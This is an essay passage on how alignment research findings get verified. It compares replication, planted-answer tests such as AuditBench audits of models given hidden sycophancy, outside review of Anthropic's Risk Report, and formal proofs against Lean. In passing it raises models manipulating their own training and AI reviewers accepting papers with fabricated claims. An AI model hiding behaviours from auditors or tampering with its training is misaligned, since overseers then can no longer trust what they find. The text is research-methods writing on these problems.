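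Using different tools is a more promising remedy than repeating the same audit, since the investigator tended to miss the same behaviours each time. In ordinary conversation, the investigator identified a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs but the model's habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. With the summaries, it identified the concern for animals in 37 runs and the habit of agreeing in 41.

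### Outside review

Reviewers from outside a laboratory can catch errors that its own staff miss or prefer not to stress, provided the laboratory lets them see enough. Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on the dangers from its own models in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reviewed the section on misalignment using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but not check the experiments behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but removed nothing.

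METR got much more access for the section on how far AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had committed to stronger security and monitoring if AI doubled the company's rate of progress. The public report said the speedup was less than twofold. From August to late October, METR studied test scores for unreleased models, training data and other internal measurements, and interviewed about 15 staff members.

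METR found that "less than two", the wording in the public report, was an understatement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

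The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. Like the popular reading of the power-seeking theorem in 2019, the problem was in what readers would take from it. Here, though, no outsider could have noticed without seeing the private figures. Soon after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, basing this on its rate of progress and what it expected of its next models, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

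METR's conclusion is hard for others to check. It estimates that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The philosopher Toby Ord reads the published test scores as showing about 1.4 times, because one model came from an unusually large training run. The scores were only part of METR's case, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions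 mean the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

One success doesn't show how often outside review works, and nobody seems to have measured this for safety reports. AI reviewers have so far done poorly on research papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study in which language models gave AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8. In another study, an automated reviewer accepted ten AI-written manuscripts, and 59 per cent of the human reviews of those manuscripts found fabricated or unsupported claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of Claude. That review may be useful, but it isn't independent.

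### Use in later work

Building on a finding also tests it, even when nobody plans a test. If the new work fails, the finding may be wrong. This check needs no extra funding, and it most often tests the results that people rely on most.

This kind of check can show that a method is useful, but it is a poor test of whether people understand the method. The Claude agents' success with CCS, for example, didn't show whether CCS finds what a model believes. Failures are also harder to interpret than in Lean, where the error message gives the line at which a proof fails. In AuditBench, some tools that did well when researchers tested them in isolation gave the investigator no advantage, partly because it often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered a basic text-continuation tool, the investigator never used it. Anyone who looked only at the success rate might have blamed the tool.

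### The six checks compared with a proof checker

The table scores each check on the five properties that stop people from building on a false lemma in Lean. The scores are rough judgements about current practice.

| Check | Every result must pass | Checking is cheap | Author need not be trusted | Dependence is recorded | Results combine safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
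| Rerunning the code | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Independent replication | No | Partly | Mostly | No | No |
| Registered predictions | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Planted answers | No | Partly | Mostly | No | No |
| Outside review | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Use in later work | No | Partly | Mostly | No | Partly |

The first column is the easiest to change because it depends on rules. A conference could refuse papers without working code, and a laboratory could refuse to base a safety decision on a finding that nobody has replicated. Cost is also becoming less of an obstacle. *RECLAIM* capped the computing time for each paper at 96 hours on a high-end chip, or $192 at its assumed price. That excludes the cost of running the agent, and the largest experiments would cost far more.

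The last column is the hardest. Like a Lean theorem, an experimental finding has conditions, such as the type of model and its training method, but nobody has a complete list of them. In AuditBench, for example, the text-continuation helper had an 86.6 per cent success rate on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Someone who rightly suspected a model like those in the hardest group, but knew only the first result, would put far too much trust in a clean audit. Use in later work gets a "partly" because a system that combines two methods tests them together, but only in the setting where people try it.

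### Tracing what depends on a withdrawn result

No registry seems to record which later findings depend on an earlier one being true. The Retraction Watch Database lists papers that journals have retracted, and citation indexes list the papers that cite them, but a citing paper may not rely on the retracted one and may even criticise it. These sources also miss most corrections of the kind seen in alignment research, because a paper doesn't need to be retracted when its figures are right but its explanation is wrong.

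Shared code shows some of what a result depends on. An analysis's list of required software will show whether it imports a faulty library, but not whether the paper assumes that readable features are learned ones.

Authors could write such assumptions down. The *Risk Report* comes closer to this than most research papers, because it divides its case into numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment is very unlikely to exist in all settings without the company knowing. One of its four supporting claims, 3.2, relies on the company's experience with training processes it deliberately designed to be adversarial. If someone showed that flaws produced on purpose are much easier to find than natural ones, a reader would know to look at 3.2 first. METR's assessment similarly includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

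Unlike Lean, which records every assumption, a handwritten list leaves out any that its authors didn't notice. For example, no one will list the assumption that a model can't manipulate its own training if no one has thought to doubt it. Even so, an incomplete list would narrow the search for the cause when a popular method fails.

### What formal methods can add to an experiment

The kernel can't check an experiment, but it can check some of the parts.

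A proof checker can check an experiment's analysis code. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and the program that marks them can read only 900 of the answers. It drops the other 100 without reporting it, marks 720 correct and gives the accuracy as 80 per cent. If the specification defines accuracy as correct answers divided by all questions asked, the figure should be 72 per cent, and an attempt to prove that the program meets the specification would fail. Rerunning the code wouldn't reveal the error, because it would give 80 per cent every time. AI systems already write programs together with proofs that they meet their specifications. Such a proof wouldn't help if the answer key were wrong, or if the questions measured something other than what the paper claimed.

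Statistical guarantees are another such check. *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025) proposes testing the program that trains a model instead of the finished model. Developers would run the whole training process in many simulated worlds, each with its own data and its own definition of failure, which could be as drastic as an AI takeover. If the process never failed in 300 worlds drawn at random, the bound for tests without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that it would fail in fewer than about 1 per cent of worlds drawn the same way. The bound is a theorem that Lean could check. But the guarantee covers the real world only if the real world resembles a typical draw from the simulations, a modelling assumption that no proof can establish. Training a model in each of 300 worlds would also be very expensive, as Kalai recognises.

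Many experimental papers also contain theorems, or borrow them from papers about simplified models, and Lean can check the proofs. Furman and colleagues studied a simplified relative of neural networks in which training can't get stuck at a second-best solution if the size of the weights meets a certain condition. AI models wrote Lean proofs of the two main theorems. The researchers put the intended statements of the theorems in a separate file and read them to make sure they matched the paper, and another program confirmed that the proofs established those statements.

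The work turned up one gap in the written proof. One step shrinks each internal connection of the network to a size that depends on the function the network has to learn. If that function is zero everywhere, the size is zero, which the paper's definition doesn't allow. The authors added the missing case, and the theorem still held. They didn't compare the paper's intermediate steps with the Lean code, and they say it remains an empirical question whether the simplified model captures anything important about real networks.

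Miranda (2026) warns in *Asking the Right Question* that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. In an experimental paper, a certificate for one theorem can make the whole paper look verified. For example, CCS could have come with a valid Lean proof that a perfect truth-detecting probe gets the best possible score. That proof would not have exposed the flaw in CCS, which is that many other probes also get that score.

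### Whether partial checks are enough

Physics and medicine have no proof checker either, but they have built up reliable knowledge by combining checks that each miss many errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 findings are false, and four independent checks each catch half of the false ones that reach them and pass all the true ones. About six false findings survive, and an argument that relies on ten of the surviving findings has about a 7 per cent chance of including a false one.

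Recent corrections in alignment research give this view some support. Researchers corrected the explanation of CCS within about a year, and METR corrected the impression left by Anthropic's report within three months. As agents improve, replication will become cheaper, and laboratories could check far more findings than they do now.

The calculation assumes that the checks miss different errors. If half of the false findings contain an error that none of the four checks can detect, such as a mistaken theory that everyone shares, about 53 false findings pass all four. An argument that relies on ten findings then has about a 44 per cent chance of including a false one, and adding more checks of the same kinds would barely reduce that chance. Tests with planted answers therefore deserve more weight than their modest scores alone would justify, because they caught errors that rerunning and replication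 would have confirmed.

The other objection is that a false safety finding, unlike the aether, can do serious harm before anyone corrects it. If METR's estimate is right, a year now brings as much progress as two years used to, so a correction that takes a year may come after people have used the false finding to approve several new models. 80,000 Hours makes the related point that each faster generation of models leaves less time to verify the next before it starts helping with research.

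Faster research could speed up the checks as well, and probably will for rerunning code. It is less likely to help as much with errors of interpretation, because METR's estimate concerns tasks with clear right answers, and noticing that a probe measures the wrong thing isn't one of them. Developers could also decline to deploy a model until the findings that its safety assessment depends on have passed a replication and a planted test, and until outsiders have seen the evidence. Those few findings would then have to pass, as proofs do in Lean, and the checking would happen before the decision to deploy instead of after it, though an error that all the checks share would still get through.
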